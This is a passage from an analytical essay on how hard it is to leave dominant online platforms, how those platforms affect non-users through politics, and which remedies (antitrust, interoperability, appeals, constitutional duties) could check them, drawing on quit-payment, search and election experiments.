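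All of this is true, but the institute's two examples of switching are different. A copy of *Middlemarch* from Alibris is as good as one from Amazon, but MeWe doesn't have the friends who stayed on Facebook. How much that matters depends on the cost of leaving, which economists have found a way to measure directly by paying people to leave.

### Four weeks without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, describes the best-known early experiment. In autumn 2018 the team recruited 2,743 American users through Facebook advertisements and asked how much money each would want to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The team then randomly assigned the 61 per cent who would accept less than $102 either to be paid $102 to deactivate or to carry on as usual.

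The people who left gained about an hour a day and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also used other social networks a little less. They knew less about the news, held less polarised views on politics and reported being slightly happier. Most went back after the four weeks, but they used the Facebook app about 22 per cent less than the people who had never left.

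That last result suggests that habit is part of what makes leaving hard. If people had known how the month would go, they would presumably have used Facebook less, so some of them probably asked for more money than they stood to lose. But the argument from alternatives depends on the loss people expect, because their fear of leaving helps a company keep them whether or not the fear is justified.

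### Quitting TikTok alone and quitting together

The Facebook experiment measured what a person gives up if she leaves while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, also measured what she would give up, or gain, if everyone around her left too. They surveyed American college students in the summer of 2023, and their main samples contained 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student answered three questions about a four-week break:

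1. How much money would she want to deactivate her account while the other students at her university kept theirs?
2. How much would she want if the researchers had also offered the other participating students money to deactivate?
3. Would she prefer that all the participating students, including her, deactivate their accounts, or that nobody did? And how much would she pay, or need, to get the first result?

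The students had a reason to answer the first question honestly. A computer drew a random sum of money, and a student the researchers picked would get that sum if it was higher than the lowest offer she had accepted. Asking for more than she needed could only make her miss an offer she would have liked. The researchers said they would check profiles and phone-usage screenshots to confirm that people had left.

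| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if others got the offer too | $39 | $37 |
| Average sum users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The same students wanted $55 to give up TikTok (first row) and would have paid $24 to be rid of it (third row). These answers are consistent because the first question compares using TikTok with leaving it alone while others stay, and the second compares the present campus with one where nobody uses it. Suppose a student's answers match the TikTok averages, and a campus where nobody uses TikTok is worth $0 to her. She would pay $24 to move there from the present campus, so the present one is worth −$24 to her. Leaving TikTok by herself would make her $55 worse off, which puts her at −$79. If the others quit and she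 didn't, she would need $39 to join them, so being the one who stays is worth $39 to her.

| | The others stay | The others quit |
|---|---|---|
| **She stays** | −$24 | $39 |
| **She quits** | −$79 | $0 |

Whatever the others do, the student does better by staying on TikTok. If every student is like her, they all stay and each ends up at −$24, although each would be at zero if nobody used it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody in it is confused, addicted or forced to open the app. Each student can leave and is right not to, so her staying is no evidence that she is glad the service exists.

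The right-hand column shows that the trap is harder to escape than it first appears. If the only problem were that each student was waiting for the others, they could agree on a date and leave together. But the average user wanted $39 to quit even when the others were quitting, only 29 per cent less than the $55 she wanted to quit alone, so someone would have an incentive to break the agreement. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may enjoy being among the few who still know what is happening on TikTok. The network effect may also be larger than that drop implies, because the offer covered only one university. Instagram users in the study estimated that 40 per cent of their mutual friends there weren't college students.

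When the researchers asked students why they still used the apps, the most common reason was fear of missing out. They also ran the experiment on map apps such as Google Maps and Waze, to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or other people's screen time. On average, the 272 map users wanted everyone to keep the map apps.

The claim that most users would prefer the service gone holds for TikTok but not for Instagram, where the figure was 46 per cent. Even the TikTok result depends on the question. When asked whether they would rather live in a world without the app, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said yes, against 57 per cent of Instagram users, reversing the order. One can reasonably conclude little more than that at least a third of each app's users felt trapped. The sample is also selective, because only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram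 users agreed to take part. The mass deactivation required two-thirds of the students at a university to join, which Instagram participants thought had a 45 per cent chance of happening. It never took place, because no university came close enough.

These sums are modest next to the cost of leaving a country. At $55 every four weeks, a student would lose about $715 a year without TikTok, or $3,575 over five years, and the loss would probably shrink as she got used to it. A five-year British work visa alone costs several times as much. But the toy model's assumed $1 cost of leaving a platform was much too low, at least for American students. If two billion people would each lose $47 by leaving, the platform could impose up to $94 billion of losses in four weeks before they all left. Most of the world's users have far less money than these students, so the real ceiling in dollars is lower.

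### The search engine that nobody tries

Unlike TikTok users, people who switch search engines have no friends to leave behind. Google nevertheless has about 90 per cent of web searches worldwide. Its founders used to tell critics that competition is only a click away, which is literally true. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested why so few people switch.

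Researchers recruited 2,354 Americans who used desktop computers, 96 per cent of whom searched mostly on Google, and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. Some participants had to choose a default search engine, with help to set it up. Only 1.2 per cent of the Google users in this group chose Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Other Google users were offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 per cent accepted. After that they could choose freely, with no further payment, and a third of those who had switched kept Bing. That is about 19 per cent of everyone who got the offer, compared with 1.2 per cent in the first group. The main difference between the groups was that one had tried Bing. Two-thirds of the people who chose to keep it said it was better than they had expected.

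A third group got $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Two months later, 46 per cent of those who accepted were still using it. When asked why, 38 per cent of them said they preferred Bing, while 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to. From these results the researchers estimated that switching takes people almost no effort, but that about a third of users do not think about which search engine they have.

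Many people needed little money to leave Google. Offering its users $1 raised Bing's share among them to 31 per cent for the two weeks, though even $25 raised it only to 74 per cent. The team estimated from its model that the median user of Google's Chrome browser would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks. That is $6.40 for four weeks, about a fifth of the $30 the median student wanted to give up TikTok or Instagram.

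Henderson's story fits these findings better than his conclusion. He spent almost an hour searching Google for a remark by the governor of Washington, then found it on Bing with a few key words. Bing had been available for years, but he had never considered using it until a speaker on a Zoom call happened to mention it.

It is less clear that Google's users protect one another, as Friedman thought the churchgoing employer's staff did. The researchers tested something similar by having their extension reverse the order of Bing's results for some of the people they had paid to use Bing. These people noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall could be due to chance, and the true fall was probably no more than 9 points. Google's experiments, which came out in court, suggested that it could make its search engine significantly worse without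 losing significant revenue. A firm that can do this has market power in the sense that matters here, even if leaving would cost each customer only a few dollars.

Still, most people in the study preferred Google, some of them strongly. The model predicts that if everybody paid attention, switched without effort and knew how good Bing was, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 per cent, and the average user would be $6 a year better off. So Google's defenders are right that quality explains most of its lead. The study covered only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, Microsoft supplied Bing data, and a fourth researcher had consulted for Google in litigation.

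### Leaving Twitter

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 gave its users a strong reason to leave, and many tried. Mastodon, a network of thousands of independently run servers whose users can follow one another, grew from about 300,000 monthly users to 2.5 million in roughly two months. By early January it had lost about 700,000 of them. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023), by He, Zia and colleagues, tracked 136,009 people who had moved and found that their contacts strongly influenced whether and where they went. Although Mastodon was designed to spread people across many servers, they clustered on a few large ones.

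Bluesky, which works much like the old Twitter, did better when people moved at the same time. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge blocked X, formerly Twitter, for ignoring court orders, and Bluesky gained more than two million users in about a week, most of them Brazilian. The block removed the usual reason for staying, that everyone else is still there. Many Americans joined after the presidential election that November, and Bluesky had 40 million accounts by the end of October 2025. But only a few million people used it on a given day, while Musk has put X's monthly users at about 600 million.

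The rival that grew fastest was Threads, which opened in July 2023 and signed up 100 million people in five days. New platforms usually start empty, but people could join Threads with their Instagram accounts and immediately follow the same people there. However, Meta owns both platforms. People who left X for Threads gained something by getting away from Musk's decisions, but they came under a company that already had more users than any other.

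Frey and Schneider point out that starting a rival is easy. Creating a new forum takes only a few steps, and a skilled user can copy an entire open-source program with one command. Getting other people to join is the difficult part. Frey and Schneider argue that this is why the internet has both more choice and more concentration than the world Hirschman wrote about, with many small communities, most of which depend on a few companies.

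### Readers, speakers and sellers

Most of these people didn't really have to choose between platforms. Someone who opens a Bluesky account can keep reading X, and using several services takes little more than time. The argument from alternatives is therefore fairly strong when applied to readers. If X hides a piece of news, a reader who also uses Reddit or a newspaper's website will probably still come across it.

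A speaker can also post on several platforms, but on each she reaches only the people who use it. Suppose 100,000 people interested in a musician's work use one platform, and 80,000 of them also use another. If the first platform expels her, she loses the other 20,000, because they use no other service where she could reach them. In 2006 the economist Mark Armstrong described how a platform has a monopoly over access to people who use only that platform, even if it competes fiercely to attract them.

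She could lose the 80,000 too, since they have to notice that she has gone and look for her elsewhere. Donald Trump had about 88 million followers when Twitter banned him in January 2021. His own network, Truth Social, opened in 2022, and a year later he had about 5 million followers there. Trump was a former president who could also speak on television, so a musician with a few thousand listeners would probably keep a smaller share.

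Sellers are in a similar position. A trader who moves from Amazon to eBay can take her stock but not her customers' reviews or her search ranking, which may have taken years to earn. Her buyers lose almost nothing, because they can buy the same goods from another trader. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's example of moving to Alibris is about a buyer, and would be much less reassuring if it were about a bookseller.

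Platforms also lose more from some departures than from others. A network would become dull if all its best-known writers left, so it may treat them well, which gives them some protection that obscure speakers hardly have.

### Parler and the companies underneath it

Parler was the kind of rival Henderson hopes for. It opened in 2018 as a social network with light moderation, and grew as Facebook and Twitter removed more political posts. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Google had already removed it from its app store on 8 January. Apple followed on the 9th, and Amazon, whose computers hosted the service, cut it off late on the 10th. All three said Parler had failed to deal with posts encouraging violence.

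Parler sued Amazon, alleging that it had conspired with Twitter, but a federal judge found very little evidence of a conspiracy and refused to order Amazon to restore Parler's hosting. If Apple, Google and Amazon each decided separately to drop Parler, as they seem to have done, they weren't a cartel, but the effect on Parler was the same.

The three refusals harmed Parler to different degrees. Many companies sell hosting, and Parler returned to the web with a smaller one in mid-February, after about five weeks. Almost every smartphone in the United States runs either Apple's or Google's software, so Parler had no third app store to try. Android users could still install the app from outside Google's store, and iPhone users could open Parler's website, but most people look for new apps in the store on their phone. Apple readmitted Parler in May, after Parler agreed to hide more posts from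 iPhone users, and Google readmitted it in September 2022.

Readers who wanted Parler's posts therefore lost less than the company did. But the case shows a weakness in the claim that rivals appear. A new social network, like an emigrant, needs someone else to admit it, and Parler needed Apple and Google. Unlike Friedman's paper merchant, they look at what they are helping to distribute, and Parler had to accept Apple's rules to return to Apple's phones. Even if those rules were good, as many people will think given what had just happened at the Capitol, that does not show that Parler or its users could easily have avoided Apple's power.

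### Two rulings on competition

American judges have examined the same question with much more evidence, and reached opposite conclusions about Google and Meta. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search, mainly through contracts that made it the default on other companies' browsers and phones. Google was paying about $26 billion a year for these contracts. The Bing experiment supports his view that defaults are important, but Allcott and colleagues think this is more because people never find out what the alternative is like than because defaults stop them from switching.

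In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Mehta took account of AI chatbots, whose makers he thought were better placed to challenge Google than almost any search company had been in decades. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own appeal the next month.

The Federal Trade Commission argued that Meta had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove competitors, and that it had a monopoly in services for keeping up with friends and family, where its rivals were Snapchat and MeWe. In November 2025 another Washington judge, James Boasberg, ruled against the commission, which had to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly and had not done so. He found that TikTok and YouTube were competing with Facebook and Instagram for users' time. Only 17 per cent of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7 per cent of the time they spent on Instagram, went to looking at posts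 from friends. When TikTok was unavailable in India, and briefly in the United States, people turned to Meta's apps, and when Meta's apps had outages they turned to TikTok and YouTube. The commission appealed in January 2026.

Boasberg's ruling is good evidence that people who use Facebook for entertainment have many alternatives. It also weakens the claim that users stay only because of their friends, since they spend only 17 per cent of their time there on friends' posts. But antitrust law made him ask where else people would spend their time, and TikTok can't replace a neighbourhood group that announces road closures just because it also shows short videos. Friends' posts may still be what a user would miss most. Time spent is a poor guide to how hard a platform is to leave, because people can rely heavily on something that takes up little of their time, such as seeing a doctor.

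### AI assistants

Lazar includes AI chatbots among the services that he thinks govern their users, and the largest now have as many users as the big social networks. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that its Gemini app had reached 1 billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), a gain of 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). A handful of companies provide most of the leading assistants, so one company's rule about which questions to answer can affect a very large number of people.

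Leaving an AI assistant should nevertheless be easier than leaving a social network. Users mostly talk to the assistant and not to each other, so a user doesn't lose her friends by moving from Gemini to ChatGPT or Claude, and she can put the same question to all three. If she has a powerful enough computer, she can also download a model and run it herself. In one way that is better than having a second bookshop, because the model's maker can't later refuse to serve her. The search experiment is still a reason for caution, since Google can put Gemini in front of people on the phones and browsers they already use, and people tend not to try what isn't in front of them. An assistant that has learned a person's habits over several years and has access to her e-mail and calendar would also be harder to replace than one that answers each question afresh.

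## What platforms do to people who have left or never joined

Facebook can still affect a woman who closes her account and never opens another. It can no longer remove her posts or choose what she reads, so the argument from alternatives implies that she is safe. But many of her neighbours still use Facebook, and if the posts they see there change how they vote, she will live under the laws that result.

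In the toy model of reach, no one could lose more than they would by going elsewhere. That limit doesn't protect this woman, because she has already gone elsewhere. To escape a law she would have to leave the country, and she would lose far more by doing that than by giving up an app. So a platform that people can leave without losing anything might still affect them in ways they can't avoid. How much this matters depends on how far a platform can change what its users believe and do.

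### From the feed to the law

Lazar (2024), in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, describes how platforms set the terms on which people communicate, such as whether they can post anonymously and which posts break the rules. Platforms also distribute attention, using software that picks a shortlist for each user from an enormous number of posts and ranks it. A post that is on nobody's shortlist stays online, but hardly anyone reads it. If the post is about an election, the ranking affects what voters know, and the winners make laws for everyone, including people who don't use the platform.

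Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, extends Pettit's idea of domination to people outside the platform. He considers the objection that users already have enough power because they can delete their accounts. He answers that opting out of services such as Google's has severe disadvantages, and that widespread use of social media probably shapes a community's politics. People who leave therefore remain subject to the platform's power through "the politicians elected and laws enacted". This second point would hold even if leaving had no disadvantages.

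His most serious example is Myanmar, where the military used Facebook to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh after the army attacked them in August 2017, and closing a Facebook account would not have protected any of them. His other examples are weaker. He writes that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to sway election results in the United States and Britain, but there is little evidence that its advertisements changed either result.

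Hamilton accepts that some research has eased fears about algorithms radicalising people, but he thinks the power to influence society compromises freedom even if no one uses it. Whether a company has that power is still a question of fact. A king with no soldiers doesn't dominate anyone, and if a company could change very few votes even by trying, the woman who left has little to fear from it.

### A reminder to vote

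The largest experiment on this took place on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) included every adult in the United States who opened Facebook that day. About 60 million saw a reminder to vote at the top of their feed, with a button to announce that they had voted and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed it. About 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no reminder.

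Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People whose reminder showed their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no reminder. The reminder without faces had no effect. They estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends, in total 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population. They assumed no effect on users they couldn't match to a record, so the true total may be higher.

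The friends in this estimate were also Facebook users, so it doesn't measure the effect on people without accounts. But nearly all the influence passed between close friends, who probably also met in person. Influence could reach people without accounts in the same way, for example when someone who has just voted mentions it to a sister over dinner.

Jones, a member of the same team, and others repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that they matched 15 million users to voting records. The raw difference in turnout, 0.17 percentage points, could have been chance. After allowing for whether people had voted in 2010, they estimated an effect of 0.24 points, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated a total of 270,000 extra voters, two-thirds of them friends of people who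 had seen the message.

A reminder that goes to everyone does little to favour either party. In 2014 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out that a company could show it only to supporters of the candidate it preferred. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. At the 2010 effect of 0.39 points, a company would need to show the message to about 138,000 supporters of one candidate to gain that many votes. At the 2012 effect it would need to reach about 224,000. There is no evidence that Facebook has done this, but by these estimates it could matter in a very close race.

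A reminder may do more when few people know that an election is coming. In *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026), an experiment with a simulated Facebook, 55 of 267 people had heard of a special election in their state before they saw reminders to vote, and 131 had heard of it afterward. In a group of the same size that saw no reminders, the number rose from 44 to 50. But people who have heard of an election may still not vote in it.

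### The 2020 election studies

Changing how people vote, or what they think, seems much harder than getting them to the polls. Before the 2020 presidential election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's researchers took part, but the academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not change significantly over three months. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* describes another study, in which researchers removed every reshared post from people's feeds.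 According to the title Tech Policy Press lists for that study, this had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) changed the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users for three months. They cut the share of posts from sources that shared a user's politics from 54 to 36 per cent. None of their eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and they could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move a typical person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

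For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Leaving had almost no effect on turnout, on hostility between the parties or on whether people thought the election legitimate. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the team had set in advance.

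An experiment removed political advertisements for six weeks before the same election for subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The researchers detected no effect on what people knew, how polarised they were or whether they took part in politics, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on Facebook advertising* (2025).

### Two experiments on X

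Researchers who worked without a platform's help have since found effects on X. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American partisans that summer. A browser extension used a language model to find posts in each person's feed that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts. For one week, the extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' feeds.

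People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling. They surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so they can't say how long the changes lasted. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

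In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked feed or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had used the ranked feed and the rest the newest-first feed.

Among people who had started on the newest-first feed, those who switched to the ranked one took more conservative positions. Of those who switched, 25 per cent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who didn't. Switchers were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Across all questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, an effect size the Facebook team had ruled out for the change it tested. The switchers' partisanship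 did not change. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that party loyalties may change much more slowly than opinions on current issues.

People who moved from the ranked feed to the newest-first one did not change their views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because they still followed accounts they had found through the ranked feed. That feed showed more conservative posts, more posts by activists and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. People who started using it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see after switching the ranking off. This may also explain why the Facebook researchers found no effect when they turned the ranking off in 2020, since their participants had already used it for years. However, the two groups on X had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may have differed in other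 ways.

About a fifth of American adults use X. If the ranked feed had changed all their opinions as much as it changed those of the people who switched to it, the share of adults who thought the Trump investigations unacceptable would have risen by roughly one point. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers studied active users, and Democrats in the sample hardly changed their minds. One point is still about four times Joe Biden's margin in Georgia in 2020, although people who changed their opinion of the investigations would not necessarily have changed their vote.

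### Why comparing users says little about outsiders

All these studies compare users who got one version of a platform with users who got another, but both groups live in the same country. If a platform changes what newspapers cover or which candidates run, it changes that for both groups, and the comparison misses it. A simple model shows the problem. Suppose a person's support for some policy, out of 100, is

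support = 50 + *b* × (1 if she uses the platform, 0 if not) + *c* × (share of the country that uses it)

Let *b* be 1 and *c* be 4, and suppose that half the country uses the platform. Users' support is then 53 and non-users' is 52. An experiment that paid a few thousand people to leave would find an effect of one point. But if the platform had never existed, everyone's support would be 50, so the platform has raised non-users' support by two points.

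Nobody knows the value of *c*. It could be zero, or negative if opponents organise in response. Allcott and colleagues warn that closing Facebook for everyone could change how people get information and what the media cover, effects their experiment could not measure. The voting experiments did measure one kind of spill-over, and it was larger than the direct effect in both elections. Although persuading a friend to vote is easier than changing her mind, this result is a reason to take *c* seriously.

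Nyhan and colleagues note that they could not measure how years of earlier use had affected people. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that Gentzkow thinks the platforms may have added to polarisation in the past even if they did little in the weeks before the 2020 election.

Small effects can also matter when they all point the same way. According to Nyhan and colleagues, a sample slightly larger than theirs could have detected a change of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice among likely voters. Biden won Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin by less than one point each, and would not have won the Electoral College without them. So their experiment could have missed a shift large enough to change the result, though it doesn't show that one occurred.

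### Newspapers, churches and radio stations

Hamilton concedes that television and newspapers have the same ability to shape what people think, and he would be willing to criticise them for it. Some of their effects were at least as large as those of platforms. In 1997 The Sun and several other British newspapers switched their support to Labour. The political scientists Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz estimated that the switch won over between 10 and 25 per cent of the papers' readers. The Labour government elected that year also governed people who had never bought The Sun.

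Churches have also changed the law for people outside them. American Protestants campaigned against alcohol through the Anti-Saloon League, and from 1920 Prohibition applied to Catholics and atheists as well. Even Facebook's role in the violence in Myanmar has a precedent. In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM urged Hutus to kill Tutsis, and the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about a tenth of the violence in the genocide to its broadcasts.

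Effects on outsiders don't by themselves justify limiting platforms as we limit states, unless we are prepared to limit churches and newspapers that way too. Most liberals would say the Anti-Saloon League was free to preach, and that a drinker's complaint was against the law the League helped pass. The platforms' defenders can add that posts change laws only after citizens have read them and made up their own minds.

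They can also point out that most persuasion has little effect. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026) places the evidence on false beliefs in a long tradition of research that finds "minimal effects" from the media, and notes that political misinformation is a tiny part of what people see on social media. It is inconsistent to dismiss a newspaper's influence because its readers think for themselves but assume that users of X cannot.

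In the older cases, the influence was visible. A reader of The Sun in 1997 could see which party it supported, and so could everyone who argued with him. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feeds, and most of those people didn't notice. A company that sent an election reminder only to one party's supporters would be even harder to catch, because nobody sees anyone else's feed. An outsider who could answer an editorial can't answer a ranking she doesn't know about. Concealment is a better reason than reach to treat platforms differently, and it applies to small platforms as well as large ones.

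### One rule for billions

A platform's size may cause another kind of harm. When one company decides what billions of people may post, its mistakes are the same everywhere. Suppose 100 editors each have a million readers, and each editor has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a true story. On average, 5 million readers miss the story, the same as if a single platform with 100 million readers had a 5 per cent chance of rejecting it. But if the editors decide independently, it is practically impossible that all 100 will reject the story, and the people who read it can tell the others. With the platform, there is a 1 in 20 chance that nobody reads it.

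Total losses don't capture this difference, since the expected loss is the same in both cases. The difference also affects non-users, because they too depend on someone finding out and telling them. So uniform rules can be harmful in themselves, not only as a larger version of an editor's ordinary mistake.

The harm predates platforms, however. From 1559 to 1966, the Catholic Church kept an index of books that believers everywhere were forbidden to read. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and banned his work, he had his last book printed in Leiden, in the Protestant Dutch Republic. Real editors were also never as independent as the 100 in the example. Three networks supplied most American television news in the 1960s, and their editors had similar backgrounds and ideas of what counted as news.

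In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that covid was man-made. It stopped in May, while scientists and intelligence agencies were still arguing over whether the virus had come from a laboratory. For those three months the company's rule covered more people than any government's could. But newspapers and magazines went on discussing the claim, and their articles helped persuade Facebook to drop the rule. They gave the claim an outlet, roughly as a publisher in Leiden had done for Galileo when the Church banned his work.

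Variety depends on whether an idea that one company rejects can still reach a large public some other way, which is a separate matter from whether users can leave. A platform might be very hard to leave in a country with a lively press, where journalists would quickly expose its mistakes. If a platform were easy to leave but every rival had copied its rules, users who left would be no closer to finding a story it had rejected.

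Uniform rules also protect people. If a company has to show everyone the same election reminder, it can't use it to help one party, and outsiders can check what it sends. Hayek valued general laws for a similar reason. Lazar complains that platforms apply their rules with no expectation of consistency, which suggests that many of those rules are less uniform than they look. Someone who has never joined should probably worry less about a published rule that is the same for three billion people than about three billion different feeds they can't see.

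## Whether the state should constrain large firms, and how

A government could make platforms publish how they rank posts, so that a woman who has never joined could at least find out what her neighbours see. That would not help a user the platform expels or a trader who can't afford to leave. Governments, courts and companies have tried several remedies for such people, and each gives them something different.

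| Remedy | What it gives a user | What she may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust and choice screens | Another service to turn to | Her friends and followers there |
| Interoperability | Contacts she can keep when she leaves | A say in the rules |
| Appeals and user votes | Voice | Anywhere else to go |
| Constitutional duties | Some of the rights she has against a state | A vote on the rules |
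| Common-carrier duties | Protection against refusal | A service free to remove what she dislikes |

### Somewhere else to go

Amit Mehta, the judge who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying to be the default search engine. According to Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, his final judgment limits Google's default contracts to one year and stops it from tying its services together in them. Google must also give qualified competitors part of its web index and some of its data on what people search for, and license its search results and text advertisements to them, so that a small rival can show Google's results while it builds its own. A rival may do this for at most 40 per cent of its queries in the first year, and for a smaller share after that.

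Sharma, whose research a Google competitor helped fund, expects little from the limits on contracts, because no other company can outbid Google for them. Soon after the judgment, Apple agreed to build Google's Gemini into its assistant, Siri. Sharma has more hope for the shared data, but competitors have had to wait for it. In May 2026, 21 months after finding that Google had a monopoly, Mehta refused to pause the judgment during the appeals. He agreed with the enforcers that compelled sharing was "still months away", so Google couldn't yet show that it would suffer harm (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026).

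The appeal judges may change the terms anyway. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December. The states that sued alongside the Justice Department want the court to ban Google from paying for default placement. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes them as saying that without a ban, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Breaking companies up has proved even harder. American agencies have tried it against large technology companies three times and failed each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

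The Bing experiment suggests that sharing data would achieve little by itself. Hunt Allcott's team estimated that giving Microsoft Google's data on searches and clicks would probably change market shares only slightly. Most of Google's users prefer it or have never tried another search engine, and giving Microsoft better data wouldn't lead them to try Bing.

Market share may be the wrong measure, though. A reader who distrusts Google's ranking gains as much from a good search engine with 2 per cent of the market as from one with 40 per cent, but the owner of a website that Google lists on its tenth page gains almost nothing from the smaller engine, because few people use it.

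The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which has bound the largest platforms since March 2024, requires Apple and Google to show phone users a list of browsers to choose from. Mozilla later reported that daily users of its Firefox browser on Apple's devices had risen by 99 per cent in Germany and 111 per cent in France. But Firefox started small, and a browser that grows from 1 to 2 per cent of the market leaves Apple's own browser about as dominant as before.

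An earlier European choice screen, for search engines on Android phones, had less effect. The economists Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo found that it reduced Google's market share by less than one percentage point. A similar measure reduced it far more in Russia, where people already knew a strong local rival, Yandex.

People who leave WhatsApp may lose touch with friends who still use it, a problem they don't face when changing browsers. The same Act therefore requires Meta to connect WhatsApp and Messenger to any rival messaging service that asks. In November 2025 Meta announced the first two services that would connect, BirdyChat and Haiket, which few people had heard of. Signal and Threema, which are better known and market themselves on privacy, had declined because they thought a connection would weaken it.

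WhatsApp's users also have to opt in, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how many do. Suppose a woman has 100 contacts on WhatsApp, each worth $1 to her, and 5 of them also use the service she would like to move to. Without a connection between the two services, leaving costs her $95. If 60 per cent of the other 95 opt in, she keeps another 57 and leaving costs $38. If only 2 per cent opt in, it costs about $93. The rule doesn't cover social networks, so it doesn't help the students who felt trapped on TikTok.

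### A say in the rules

From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its main policies, and promised to obey the result if 30 per cent of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted on its proposal to end these votes, and nearly nine in ten opposed it. Facebook had about a billion users, so the result would have been binding only if some 300 million had voted, and the company went ahead with the change.

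Defenders of the argument from alternatives can take the low turnout as evidence that users don't much want a vote, but it doesn't show that they were content, because one vote among millions is very unlikely to change the result. Facebook had also chosen the threshold, and it could abolish the system whenever it liked.

Meta's Oversight Board has lasted longer. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but in 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and published only 53 decisions. Lazar complains that users have almost no part in writing the rules. The European Union's Digital Services Act reaches far more people, and it requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post and to reconsider if the user complains. By the European Commission's count, users have challenged about 165 million decisions since 2024, and platforms have reversed roughly 30 per cent of them.

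These appeals correct many mistakes and give users something like the tribunals Pettit wants. But an appeal only helps when the company has misapplied its own rules, so a user who objects to the rule itself will lose.

### Treating a company as a government

In the 1940s the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned the whole of Chickasaw, Alabama, including its streets, and paid the deputy sheriff who policed it. He arrested Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, for handing out religious literature near the post office after the company told her to stop. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court reversed her trespass conviction. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that the more an owner opens property to the public for his own advantage, the more the public's rights limit the owner's rights.

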